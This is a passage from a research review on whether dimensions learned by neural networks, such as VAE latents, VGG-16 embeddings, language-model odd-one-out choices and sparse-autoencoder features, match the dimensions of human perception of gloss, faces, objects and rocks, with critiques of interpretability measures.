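The transformed features and all the predicted choices are the same as before. A network with one feature for colour and one for length would get the same score as a network whose two features are different mixtures of colour and length.

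A network that predicts human judgements well after such fitting therefore contains the information needed to predict them, or at least something that varies with that information in the test pictures. But the network's own dimensions may not be the ones people use.

Giving each feature a single weight is more informative because it keeps the network's axes. In Avitan and Golan's results, this raised average agreement from 43% to 49%, and letting the features mix raised it to 55%. About half of the improvement therefore required combining features into new directions. Thirty such directions did as well as a full transformation. This is some evidence that individual features are not the dimensions people use, but it is not conclusive, because mixing also lets the fitting adjust far more numbers, about 4.2 million instead of 2,048 for a network with 2,048 features.

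## Do dimensions learned without labels line up with human perception?

Fitting thousands of weights to human judgements can hide large differences between a network and people. In a stricter test, researchers fix the network's dimension before looking at the human data. They have tested three things this way: distances in the whole latent space, a direction found in the space after training, and a single latent exactly as the network learned it. Because of the rotation problem, only testing single latents can show that a network's own axes match those of perception.

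### Gloss, and mistakes about gloss

A surface looks glossy mainly because of its specular reflectance, which is how strongly it reflects light the way a mirror does. But its shape and the lighting also affect the highlights we see. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested whether a network could learn to separate these causes from images alone.

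They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces. About half had high reflectance and half had low reflectance, while the depth of the bumps, the colour and the lighting varied independently. They then trained ten copies of a PixelVAE, a VAE with ten latents that predicts the image one pixel at a time from the latent values and the pixels it has already drawn. Each copy started from different random weights. For comparison, they trained ten copies of a supervised network to sort the same images into high and low gloss.

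After training, the team looked for gloss in the PixelVAE's latent space with a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates high-reflectance images from low-reflectance ones. It sorted new images with 99.3% accuracy. The team used each image's distance from the boundary as its predicted gloss, with positive values on the glossy side. Finding the boundary required labels, but these were the physical reflectances from the rendering program, so no human judgement influenced the predictions.

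All ten latents together predicted the properties of the scene much better than any single latent did, so the individual latents were not aligned with these properties. The study therefore tested a direction found after training.

Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces from 1 to 6. The PixelVAE's predictions explained 84% of the variation in their ratings, more than the surfaces' true reflectance (73%) or the supervised network's predictions (40%).

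Storrs and colleagues also generated series of five new images by moving in small steps along the gloss direction. When people sorted each series from least to most glossy, their order closely followed the steps, so moving along this direction changes how glossy an image looks to people.

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that two systems work alike, because both may simply be accurate. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one work differently but agree because both measure temperature. If both read two degrees too high on humid days and correctly on dry ones, they probably share some sensitivity to humidity.

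To test for shared errors about gloss, the team rendered series of seven surfaces with the same reflectance but increasingly deep bumps. Someone who perceived reflectance correctly would find all seven equally glossy. Two groups of 20 people compared pairs of surfaces from 20 such series. They usually saw surfaces with deeper bumps as glossier, but in seven series the surfaces with intermediate bumps looked glossiest.

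The PixelVAE correctly predicted whether perceived gloss would rise steadily or peak in the middle for 18 of the 20 series. Its median R², the share of the variation that its predictions explained, was 0.71. The supervised network's was −1.45, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The PixelVAE could not have matched people's judgments by estimating reflectance accurately, because the true reflectance never changed within a series.

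The team had chosen series on which the two networks disagreed. This is an efficient way to decide between them, but it probably exaggerates how much they differ on ordinary surfaces. In a further experiment, the team chose 40 pairs of images to cover the full range of the PixelVAE's predictions. Each pair showed the same material with different bumps or lighting. The PixelVAE's predictions correlated at 0.70 with people's choices of the glossier image, compared with 0.64 for the features of a network trained with labels to recognise objects. This much smaller lead suggests that learning without labels is not the only way to acquire human-like errors.

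People and the PixelVAE may make the same errors because both rely on the same features of highlights. Earlier research had found that surfaces look glossier when their highlights cover more area, have more contrast or are sharper. Reducing the area, contrast or sharpness of the highlights also lowered the gloss that the PixelVAE predicted. A lack of information in the images is an unlikely explanation for the shared errors, since networks trained on the true reflectances recovered them almost perfectly.

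However, the network's predictions did not measurably change when the team moved the highlights sideways so that they no longer fitted the bumps. People see gloss only when highlights fit the surface. Storrs and colleagues suspect the network did not learn this because its training images contained too little information about three-dimensional shape.

A later study makes simple highlight features look more important. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, used 3,888 images that combined 36 shapes with 36 lighting environments. Online participants adjusted a reference object until it looked as glossy as the one in the image. Their settings correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance, so their errors were large. They mostly made the same errors, as one person's settings typically correlated at 0.86 with the average of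 the others'.

Morimoto and colleagues trained some networks on these human settings and others on the true reflectance. The smallest network had a single filter, which compares one small pattern with every part of the image and keeps the strongest response. After training on human settings, its outputs correlated at 0.65 with people's settings for shapes or lighting absent from its training data. No network trained on true reflectance matched people's settings as closely, even one whose outputs correlated at about 0.9 with the true values. The filter's pattern, a bright blob with one or two diagonal ridges, responds strongly to highlights.

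A network might therefore make many of the same errors as people just by responding to highlights, without separating reflectance from shape and lighting. The main comparison included no unsupervised network, so we do not know how well a PixelVAE would predict these more varied judgements. The single filter captured one effect that the PixelVAE missed, usually predicting less gloss when the highlights moved out of place.

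The PixelVAE results are good evidence that a network can learn a direction close to a human perceptual dimension. They do not show that people use gloss to judge overall similarity, because people in all these experiments were asked about gloss directly.

### Single latents and single neurons

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used the latent axes as learned but compared them with neurons instead of human judgements. The recordings came from 159 neurons in a part of the macaque inferotemporal cortex that responds to faces, and were made while two monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of human faces. The team trained β-VAEs on face photographs from the same collection and tested whether single latents could account for the responses of single neurons.

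An earlier version of the study, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, sets out how they measured this. For each neuron, a regression predicts its response from all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. If R_d is the size of the weight on latent *d*, and p_d is R_d divided by the sum of all these sizes, the neuron's score before averaging is

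1 + Σ_d p_d log_D p_d

where D is the number of latents. The score is 1 if one latent has all the weight and 0 if every latent has the same weight. The team then averaged over neurons, counting those with larger total weights more heavily.

Suppose there are four latents and a neuron responds only to the one that tracks smiling, which gives the neuron a score of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that two latents each mix smiling and hairstyle equally, the regression has to weight both equally and the score falls to 0.5, even though it could predict the neuron's response just as accurately as before. This measure therefore depends on the axes, unlike RSA with straight-line distances or a full linear transformation.

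The β-VAEs scored higher than every other model tested, including an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, principal components and two networks trained to recognise individual faces. They also scored higher than the active appearance model, a largely handmade description of facial shape and texture that had previously been the best account of these neurons.

Higgins and colleagues then replaced the real neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of the recorded responses. The β-VAE's score fell almost to the level of a random model with equally sparse weights. The latents therefore matched individual neurons much better than mixtures of neurons, as we would expect if the network and this part of the brain shared some axes.

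The team trained 400 β-VAEs, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β. Networks that separated the factors better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96. The comparison with rival models used 51 of the networks with the best separation, so it shows what a β-VAE can learn. A single training run may well do worse, since Locatello and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the seed.

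The match is also incomplete. The β-VAE's latents captured only some of the ways faces vary, and together they explained less of the neurons' activity than most of the rival models. Only about 10% of neurons had a single latent that explained more than half as much of their activity as all 50 dimensions of the best rival did.

The latents were also not always easy to name. The team asked 300 people to label 11 latents, choosing from 17 options such as age or the presence of a smile. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for one latent to 71% for another.

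The monkeys only looked at the faces, so the study does not show which properties they would use to judge similarity. Even if human neurons have the same axes, people's similarity judgements might depend on directions that no single neuron encodes.

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, compared disentangled latents with human brain scans. They trained a VAE on photographs of celebrities, with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between latents. They agreed on names for 16 of its 24 latents, including smile, skin tone and head angle. The scans came from four people who each viewed about 8,000 faces.

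Soulos and Isik found that weighted sums of the disentangled model's latents predicted activity in two face-selective brain regions about as well as weighted sums of an ordinary VAE's latents. This isn't evidence for or against the disentangled axes, because the two latent spaces contained very similar information and a weighted sum can undo a rotation. When they tested latents one at a time, the latents for smile and skin tone predicted activity in the fusiform face area, but so did the one for the picture's background and one they could not name. They caution that a latent can predict activity in a region that doesn't represent the property the latent encodes.

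### Judging which faces are alike

In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared networks with human judgements of faces. On each trial, a participant saw six computer-generated faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each of the 14 participants completed 7,200 trials across four colleagues.

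The team predicted the ratings from five networks with the same basic design. Three had learned to tell people apart. The fourth was an ordinary autoencoder, and the fifth was an autoencoder that redrew each face from the front, whatever the original angle. The fifth was trained without names or categories, but it did need matched pictures of the same person from different angles.

The two autoencoders gave the best predictions, with the front-view version slightly ahead. They did about as well as the exact three-dimensional shapes of the faces, which the researchers knew because they had generated the faces. This is a good result for learning without labels, but the first 512 principal components of the raw pixels did almost as well, so predicting these ratings did not require a sophisticated representation.

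The models differed more clearly when tested on other images. Twelve new participants tried to identify the colleagues from altered faces, including faces turned 30 degrees to the side. On the turned faces, the autoencoders matched people's performance much better than the pixel components did, a difference that was not apparent from a good score on front-facing images. The pixel components still did slightly better than the front-view autoencoder on faces altered to look 80 years old.

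Like the gloss researchers, Daube et al. tested directions they found after training. But they found them by fitting weights to each participant's ratings of resemblance to each colleague, and their attempts to predict the ratings without fitting failed. The results therefore show that the autoencoders contained useful information about resemblance, not that individual latents matched the properties people used. Daube et al. also trained VAEs with several values of β, and changing β made little difference to the latent space.

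In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of faces on a touchscreen according to how different the two faces in each pair looked. They then compared these judgements with distances in the whole space of each of 16 models. In their basic comparison, they did not fit the models to the judgements.

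The researchers generated the study's faces with the Basel Face Model, which describes a face by 398 principal components of shape and texture. The model's makers computed these components from three-dimensional scans of 200 people. Principal component analysis uses no labels, so this space was also learned without them, although the study did not include a VAE.

Distances in the Basel space predicted the judgements well. In the main experiment, only the active appearance model and a network trained with labels to identify faces did significantly better. But GIST, a simple summary of the edges in an image, also did very well. The models' predictions correlated at 0.81 with one another on average, so the experiment could not clearly separate the best ones. The faces were generated from the Basel space, which may have helped or hurt the Basel model.

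Jozwik and colleagues then measured distance using only the four directions in the Basel space that best captured height, weight, age and gender. These distances predicted the judgements substantially worse than distances in the whole space. The researchers acknowledge that the faces may not have varied enough in these respects. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the directions that are easiest to name account for most of what people notice.

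The study also tested whether how different two faces look depends on the direction in which they differ. Fifteen participants returned six months later to judge new pairs, which had the same distances and angles as the originals but lay in different directions. Their judgements correlated at about 0.77 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.85 when they had judged the original faces twice. Direction therefore seemed to matter little, and the delay may explain part of the drop.

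These results don't rule out that people have preferred axes for faces. The pairs differed on hundreds of components at once, and for such pairs city-block distance is almost proportional to straight-line distance, so the results would look much the same whether or not people add up differences along particular axes. Pairs that differ on only one or two dimensions would give a clearer answer.

The table lists the results for dimensions learned without labels. Only Higgins and colleagues checked whether mixing the axes would make a match worse, and they compared the axes with monkey neurons.

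| Study | Learned dimensions | Compared with | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storrs and colleagues | PixelVAE, 10 latents | Human gloss judgements | A direction found afterwards from physical reflectance | Explained 84% of the variation in ratings and predicted many human errors |
| Higgins and colleagues | β-VAE latents | 159 macaque neurons | Latent axes as learned | Matched single neurons better than any rival model, but captured only some face dimensions |
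| Soulos and Isik | Disentangled VAE, 24 latents | Human brain scans | The whole space with fitted weights, then single latents | Predicted activity about as well as an ordinary VAE |
| Daube and colleagues | Autoencoders, 512 latents | Ratings of resemblance to known faces | Directions found afterwards from human ratings | Best of five networks, with pixel components close behind |
| Jozwik and colleagues | 398 principal components of faces | Face dissimilarity judgements | Whole space, without fitting | Close to the best models; four nameable directions did much worse |

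## When human and network dimensions are extracted in the same way, do they match?

The gloss and face studies tested dimensions for one property or one kind of image at a time. To compare a whole set of human dimensions with a network's, researchers need to extract both sets in the same way. They can do this by giving the network the odd-one-out task too and analysing its choices with the program used for people's choices.

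### VGG-16 as a participant

Mahner and colleagues extracted human and network dimensions in the same way in their 2025 study of VGG-16. They used 24,102 photographs, 13 of each of the 1,854 objects. They computed the network's choices from the features in its second-to-last layer, using the dot product to measure similarity, much as Muttenthaler's team had done for other networks. This gave 20 million choices, compared with 4.7 million from people.

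They then fitted a non-negative embedding to each set with VICE, the successor to SPoSE. Each fit started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects. After 32 runs from different starting values, they kept the most reproducible result, which had 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people. The closeness of these numbers means little, because the number of dimensions depends on the method. Mahner and colleagues needed only 35 for people when they used SRF. The 70 dimensions captured 84% of the variation in VGG-16's similarities, so they summarise the layer fairly well.

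Many of VGG-16's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, technology, roundness and greenness. Two lab members, who did not know which dimensions came from people, rated each one as visual, semantic (about what a thing is or what one knows about it), mixed, or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, and only a few were mixed. A much larger share of VGG-16's dimensions were visual or mixed. Only five of the 68 human dimensions and six of VGG-16's 70 were unclear.

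The difference does not seem to come from the instructions people received. They had been told to focus on the object, whereas VGG-16 processes the whole picture, including the background. In a follow-up test, 622 new participants judged 300 triplets, with some participants told to consider the whole image. Participants given different instructions agreed with each other as much as those given the same instructions. Four other networks also leaned towards visual dimensions, including Barlow Twins, which learned without labels, and the image-text network CLIP, which leaned less. Training without labels therefore cannot be the main cause, since networks trained with labels have the same bias.

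### Checks that the network's dimensions passed

Before comparing the two sets directly, Mahner and colleagues tested whether VGG-16's dimensions deserved their names. They fitted a regression that predicted each dimension from the network's features, which allowed them to score any new image. They then made three checks:

1. Heatmaps showed which parts of a picture most influenced its score on a dimension. These were generally the parts that the dimension's name would suggest.
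2. An image generator produced 100,000 random pictures. The team took those with the highest scores on a dimension and adjusted them step by step to raise the scores further. The resulting pictures fitted the names.
3. The team edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved. The scores largely rose and fell as predicted.

Martin Hebart, the study's senior researcher, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* that the network's dimensions looked very similar to human ones at first.

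Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the VGG-16 dimension that correlated with it most strongly. A few pairs reached about 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually from there. VGG-16's best matches are about as close as a typical match between dimensions from two SPoSE runs on the same human choices. Accounting for 95% of the agreement between the similarity tables (0.55) took 40 of VGG-16's dimensions, added in order of fit, so the agreement did not come from just a few excellent pairs.

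The team found mismatches by looking for images that scored high on one dimension in a pair and low on the other. In the human set, the animal dimension was consistently high for animals. Its VGG-16 counterpart was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects, perhaps because it responds partly to textures and surroundings that are common in photographs of animals. The human dimension for string had a counterpart that also included thin, curvy things that were not string-like.

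The three checks were poorly suited to finding this. A heatmap centred on a dog's face would fit either an animal dimension or one that covers both animals and cages. Generating an image with a very high score shows one thing that raises the score, but gives no information about the animals that score low.

To find out which dimensions mattered for actual choices, the team deleted one dimension at a time and recalculated the predicted probabilities. In the earlier example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, deleting redness cuts the probability of pairing the tomato with the lipstick from 67% to 21%, while deleting throwability raises it to 79%. Redness is therefore the most relevant dimension for that choice. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions were even more dominant in people's choices than in the list of human dimensions. For VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions mattered more.

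This method does not test VGG-16's own axes. The network's choices depend only on dot products, so rotating its space would not change them or the 70 dimensions fitted to them. Sparsity and non-negativity determine the axes for both the network and people. The study divides the disagreement between two similarity tables into parts that can be named, which is far more informative than a single correlation of 0.55. But a good match would still not show that individual units in VGG-16 follow human dimensions.

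### Asking language models for the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues repeated the 4.7 million human trials with two models that can answer in words, both now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Both models had to pick the odd one out and explain the choice.

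Du and colleagues fitted SPoSE to the answers and kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human set, after finding that predictions hardly improved beyond about 60. Sixty of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones were easy to describe with a single label.

A model's dimension counted as strongly related to a human one if the two correlated above 0.4. By this standard, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart. With the threshold at 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. Both thresholds are low, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for 16% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.2 means 4%. Across 1,854 objects, even 0.2 is unlikely to be pure chance, but two dimensions that correlate that weakly can mean quite different things.

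Human dimensions are more semantic than VGG-16's but more visual than those of the two language models. People had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things that the language models lacked, while the language models had dimensions for narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. When people grouped objects by redness, GPT-3.5 might group them by whether they protect the wearer. SimCLR, a vision network trained without labels, produced hardly any semantic dimensions under the same analysis.

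GPT-3.5 could hardly have used colour, because it saw no pictures and a definition of a lipstick need not mention red. Du and colleagues found that richer descriptions of the photographs brought a language model's choices closer to people's. It would be fairer to compare GPT-3.5 with people who read the words without seeing the objects. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* describes an experiment that collected over 1.3 million choices from such people. But missing pictures cannot explain why Gemini had dimensions for roundness and graininess but none for red or black.

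The team also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people who had viewed thousands of everyday scenes. Nobody had made odd-one-out choices about those scenes, so the researchers trained a regression to predict all 66 dimensions from CLIP's features and applied it to each scene. Gemini's dimensions predicted brain activity nearly as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well. When the researchers compared similarity tables instead, Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's about 60%.

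These results are weaker evidence for matching dimensions than they may appear. The human and model dimensions both passed through CLIP before they were compared, which could have made them more alike. Neither comparison depends much on the choice of axes, so the brain data support shared information but don't show that the axes are shared.

### Why prompted choices differ from computed ones

Mahner and colleagues calculated VGG-16's choices from the features in one layer, where larger features count proportionally more, rather than having the network answer a question. A model that answers a prompt does much more computation after forming such features. It processes the three objects together with the instructions, so it can emphasise some properties, ignore others and draw on facts about the objects.

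Prompting a model for choices and computing from its features can give quite different similarities. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on two open models with 48 objects. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and at 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images. Qwen2-VL's prompted similarities also agreed much better with people's (0.70) than its computed ones did (0.42), while for Llama 3.1 the two were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49). The Qwen2-VL features came only from the part of the model that processes images, so some of its gap may reflect what the language part adds rather than the difference between the methods.

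A prompted answer can also draw on what people have written about similarity. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of sensory stimuli, such as colours and musical pitches. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use to describe pitch. Language evidently contains a lot of information about human perception. Predicting the next word requires no labels, but the training text includes many comparisons made by people, so a match with human judgments is less surprising than it would be for a network trained only on photographs.

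### Rocks and Procrustes alignment

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match of any of these studies. The researchers used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Models such as GPT-4o rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and for ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, the researchers computed distances between features instead. They then used multidimensional scaling to build an eight-dimensional space for each model. They chose eight dimensions to match an earlier study of human ratings of the same rocks.

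The axes of such a space are arbitrary, so comparing the first model axis with the first human axis would be pointless. The researchers first used Procrustes alignment, which moves one set of points as close as possible to another. If xᵢ is the position of rock i in the model's space and yᵢ its position in the human one, the method looks for the transformation that minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − (D Q xᵢ + t)‖²

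Here Q rotates or reflects the space, t shifts it, and D stretches or shrinks each dimension. Many versions of the method allow only one overall change of scale, but this study scaled each dimension separately.

In the earlier example of four objects, the first coordinate on the turned axes had the values 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83 for A, B, C and D, which correlate at 0.71 with their sizes (0, 2, 0 and 2). Procrustes alignment turns the axes back by 45 degrees, which raises the correlation to 1.

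After alignment, Sanders and colleagues correlated each model's coordinates with the human ones. The table gives these correlations for four of the models. The GPT-4o figures are for a prompt that encouraged the model to use the middle of the scale.

| Human dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
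| Rough or smooth texture | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Red–green hue was the main failure. When the researchers used ten dimensions for GPT-4o instead of eight and aligned that space with the human one, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Little of this rise comes from the extra freedom that more dimensions give the alignment. With 360 rocks, the best weighting of ten columns of random numbers would typically correlate at only about 0.17 with a human dimension. GPT-4o's ratings therefore did reflect hue. Hue probably affected them so little that an eight-dimensional space captured other differences instead, whereas eight dimensions were enough to capture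 hue in the human ratings.

The evidence from Sanders and colleagues supports the claim that each model's space contains directions close to the human dimensions, which is weaker than their conclusion that they have identified axes people and models share. The alignment used the human answers to find those directions, so a model whose own axes were lightness plus shininess and lightness minus shininess would have scored just as well. The human space has the same ambiguity, as its axes were named using separate ratings of properties such as lightness and grain size.

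Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, take a view close to the holism described earlier, on which two spaces can be the same even if one must be rotated to match the other. That is a reasonable position about what a space represents, but it does not help determine which properties people can attend to separately, since attention in Nosofsky's model stretches particular axes. The rock study also stretched dimensions by different amounts, which changes the distances and therefore the relations that Ramidi and Scharp consider essential.

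### A cleaner picture of human perception?

In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. Sanders and colleagues put positions from each space into the Generalized Context Model to predict how often people would put each rock in each category. In the simplest version of the model, two of the networks' spaces predicted people's choices better than the space built from human similarity ratings, which explained 83.5% of the variation. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% and Llama 4 Scout's 86.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL's explained only 75.7% and ResNet-50's 55.0%.

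This is good evidence that GPT-4o's similarities help predict behaviour, but again it does not test whether individual dimensions match human ones. The simplest version uses straight-line distance and weights every dimension equally, so rotating the space would not change its predictions. Qwen2.5-VL illustrates the difference between matching dimensions and predicting behaviour. After alignment, its dimensions matched the human ones slightly better than GPT-4o's did on average (0.76 against 0.75), but it predicted categorisation much less well.

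Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings predict people better than people's own ratings do because the model captures a "denoised" version of human perception. The human data were noisy, because most pairs had only one or two ratings. If 30% of the variation in single ratings reflected real differences between pairs and the rest were noise, averaging two ratings would raise that share to 46%, and averaging 20 would raise it to 90%. Multidimensional scaling removes some of the noise, since each rock's position depends on 359 pairs, but probably not all of it.

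So GPT-4o's space may have predicted categorisation better only because the human space was based on a small sample of ratings. Collecting 20 ratings per pair for a subset of the rocks would help to settle this. If the human space then predicted categorisation as well as GPT-4o's, a lack of data would be enough to explain GPT-4o's original lead. That lead was small in a fuller version of the model, which added five rated properties and let the weights of the dimensions vary. In that version, the human space explained 92.1%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-4o's and 91.8% for Llama 4 Scout's.

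GPT-4o's similarity ratings might also reflect geological knowledge. If it identifies two rocks as granite, it may rate them as more alike than they look. People who have just learned to sort rocks into geological categories will often put both together, so this knowledge would improve the predictions even if GPT-4o's perception of the rocks were no cleaner.

A model can also be consistent without choosing as people do. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* compared GPT-4o with people on an odd-one-out task with materials. A fitted space reproduced GPT-4o's choices considerably more accurately than people's, which suggests that the model was more consistent. But GPT-4o and people made the same choice only 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

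### Why the studies reach different answers

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as a match. Mahner and colleagues, who studied VGG-16, compared the dimensions as the fitting produced them. Sanders and colleagues, who studied rocks, first searched each space for the best directions, which can only improve the match. Du and colleagues didn't search but accepted much weaker correlations. A correlation of 0.80 is therefore harder to reach in the VGG-16 study than in the rock study, and neither result is comparable to a count of dimensions that correlate above 0.4.

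The match also depends on the stimuli. Rocks differ mainly in how they look, so the match suffers little if a network leans towards visual properties. Comparing animals, tools and desserts also requires knowledge of what they are, and VGG-16's dimensions capture less of that knowledge than people's do. This could explain why even ResNet-50, which learned to classify photographs much as VGG-16 did, matched people fairly well on the grain size of rocks.

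It is unclear whether language training explains why GPT-4o and its relatives did better than CLIP, and CLIP better than ResNet-50, because the researchers prompted GPT-4o and its relatives for answers but computed distances for the other two. CLIP's smaller visual bias in the VGG-16 study is better evidence for an effect of language, because the researchers computed choices from features for every network there. Differences between networks trained on images alone also matter. In the comparison of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues found that those with more widely shared dimensions agreed better with people.

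Extracting more dimensions can make the match look better or worse. Two more dimensions revealed hue in GPT-4o's ratings of rocks, but in the language models' 66 dimensions, food had split into fruit, vegetables and frozen treats. If one system has a single food dimension and another has three narrower ones, each narrow dimension correlates only moderately with the broad one, even if both systems treat food in much the same way.

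Finally, imposing the same constraints on the human and network dimensions could create some of the resemblance, since any sparse, non-negative description tends to pick out groups of objects that share something. But the constraints alone are not enough to produce interpretable dimensions. When Du and colleagues applied their method to random representations, the dimensions had no recognisable meaning. Mahner and colleagues used the same constraints for the human and VGG-16 embeddings, yet uninterpretable dimensions carried 8.0% of the weight in VGG-16's embedding and 3.8% in the human one.

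## Why is a dimension that looks meaningful to researchers not thereby psychologically valid?

Researchers usually name a learned dimension in one of two ways. They look at the images that score highest on it, or they raise and lower one latent while keeping the others fixed and watch how the redrawn picture changes. If the top images are all red, they call the dimension redness. To conclude that people judge similarity by this dimension, they must also assume three things:

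1. The dimension follows redness across all images, including those with middling and low scores.
2. The network has the dimension because of what it learned, and not because of the researchers' methods and choices.
3. People use redness when they judge how alike things are.

A good name makes each assumption somewhat more likely, but all three can be false.

### What the top images leave out

In the comparison of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues showed online raters the 64 highest-scoring images for a dimension, out of 22,248, and asked what they had in common. Two dimensions could have the same top 64 images but rank all the others differently. For example, VGG-16's counterpart to the animal dimension in humans gave some animals very low scores, which nobody could have noticed from its highest-scoring images.

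The top images can also fit several names. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the best-known example of a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of such neurons, now argues that it responds to a V shape common to both. The same images have therefore been named both "cats and cars" and "V shape". To choose between the names, someone would have to test other images, such as a plain V or a cat whose face shows no V.

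People can disagree about a dimension even when they describe it broadly. Mahner and colleagues asked raters only whether the top images for a dimension shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. A typical rater agreed with the majority 67% of the time.

### Interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing

If interpretable features show what a network has learned, a network with random weights should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with randomized weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

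For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. They did little better than chance in a control condition where a word received a new random code every time it appeared, so an overly easy test does not explain the result.

A random network still gives the same word the same code, so it can have features that respond to one word and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that most features of the random networks responded to only one word or a few, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to single words in later layers. An untrained vision network would probably also give similar outputs for two mostly green photographs, so a dimension called "green" might come from the photographs rather than from training.

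In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation of a network against explicit alternatives, which could include a network with random weights.

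The extraction method can also produce interpretable features when the network has been trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions within about 37 degrees of random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

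They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, to see whether autoencoders would find them. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, chiefly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%. Researchers who study a real network don't know its true directions, so they can't tell whether an autoencoder has found nearly all of them or only a small share.

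Repeating the extraction on the same network often gives a different list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to break down a network's activity, but not a complete and universal list of the features the network uses. Treating it as a list of the features people use would be even riskier.

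### Scores that reward the designer's factors

Instead of relying on names, researchers can give a network a disentanglement score. The best-known score, from Higgins and colleagues' work on the β-VAE, requires images that a program has generated from known factors, such as position and size. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one factor and generate pairs of images that agree on it but differ at random on the others.
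2. Run both images in each pair through the encoder, and average the absolute difference on each latent over many pairs.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to work out from these differences which factor was held constant. Its accuracy is the score.

Suppose a designer generates rectangles from a width w and a height h, which vary over the same range. If a network has one latent for width and one for height, the classifier can identify which factor was held constant 100% of the time, because the latent for that factor doesn't change. A second network has the latents w + h, which is overall size, and w − h, which is elongation. When width is constant, both latents change by the difference in height, and when height is constant, both change by the difference in width. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it scores 50%, which is chance, even if people compare rectangles by size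 and elongation. The score measures agreement with the designer's factors, so a network can score badly because its dimensions match the ones people use.

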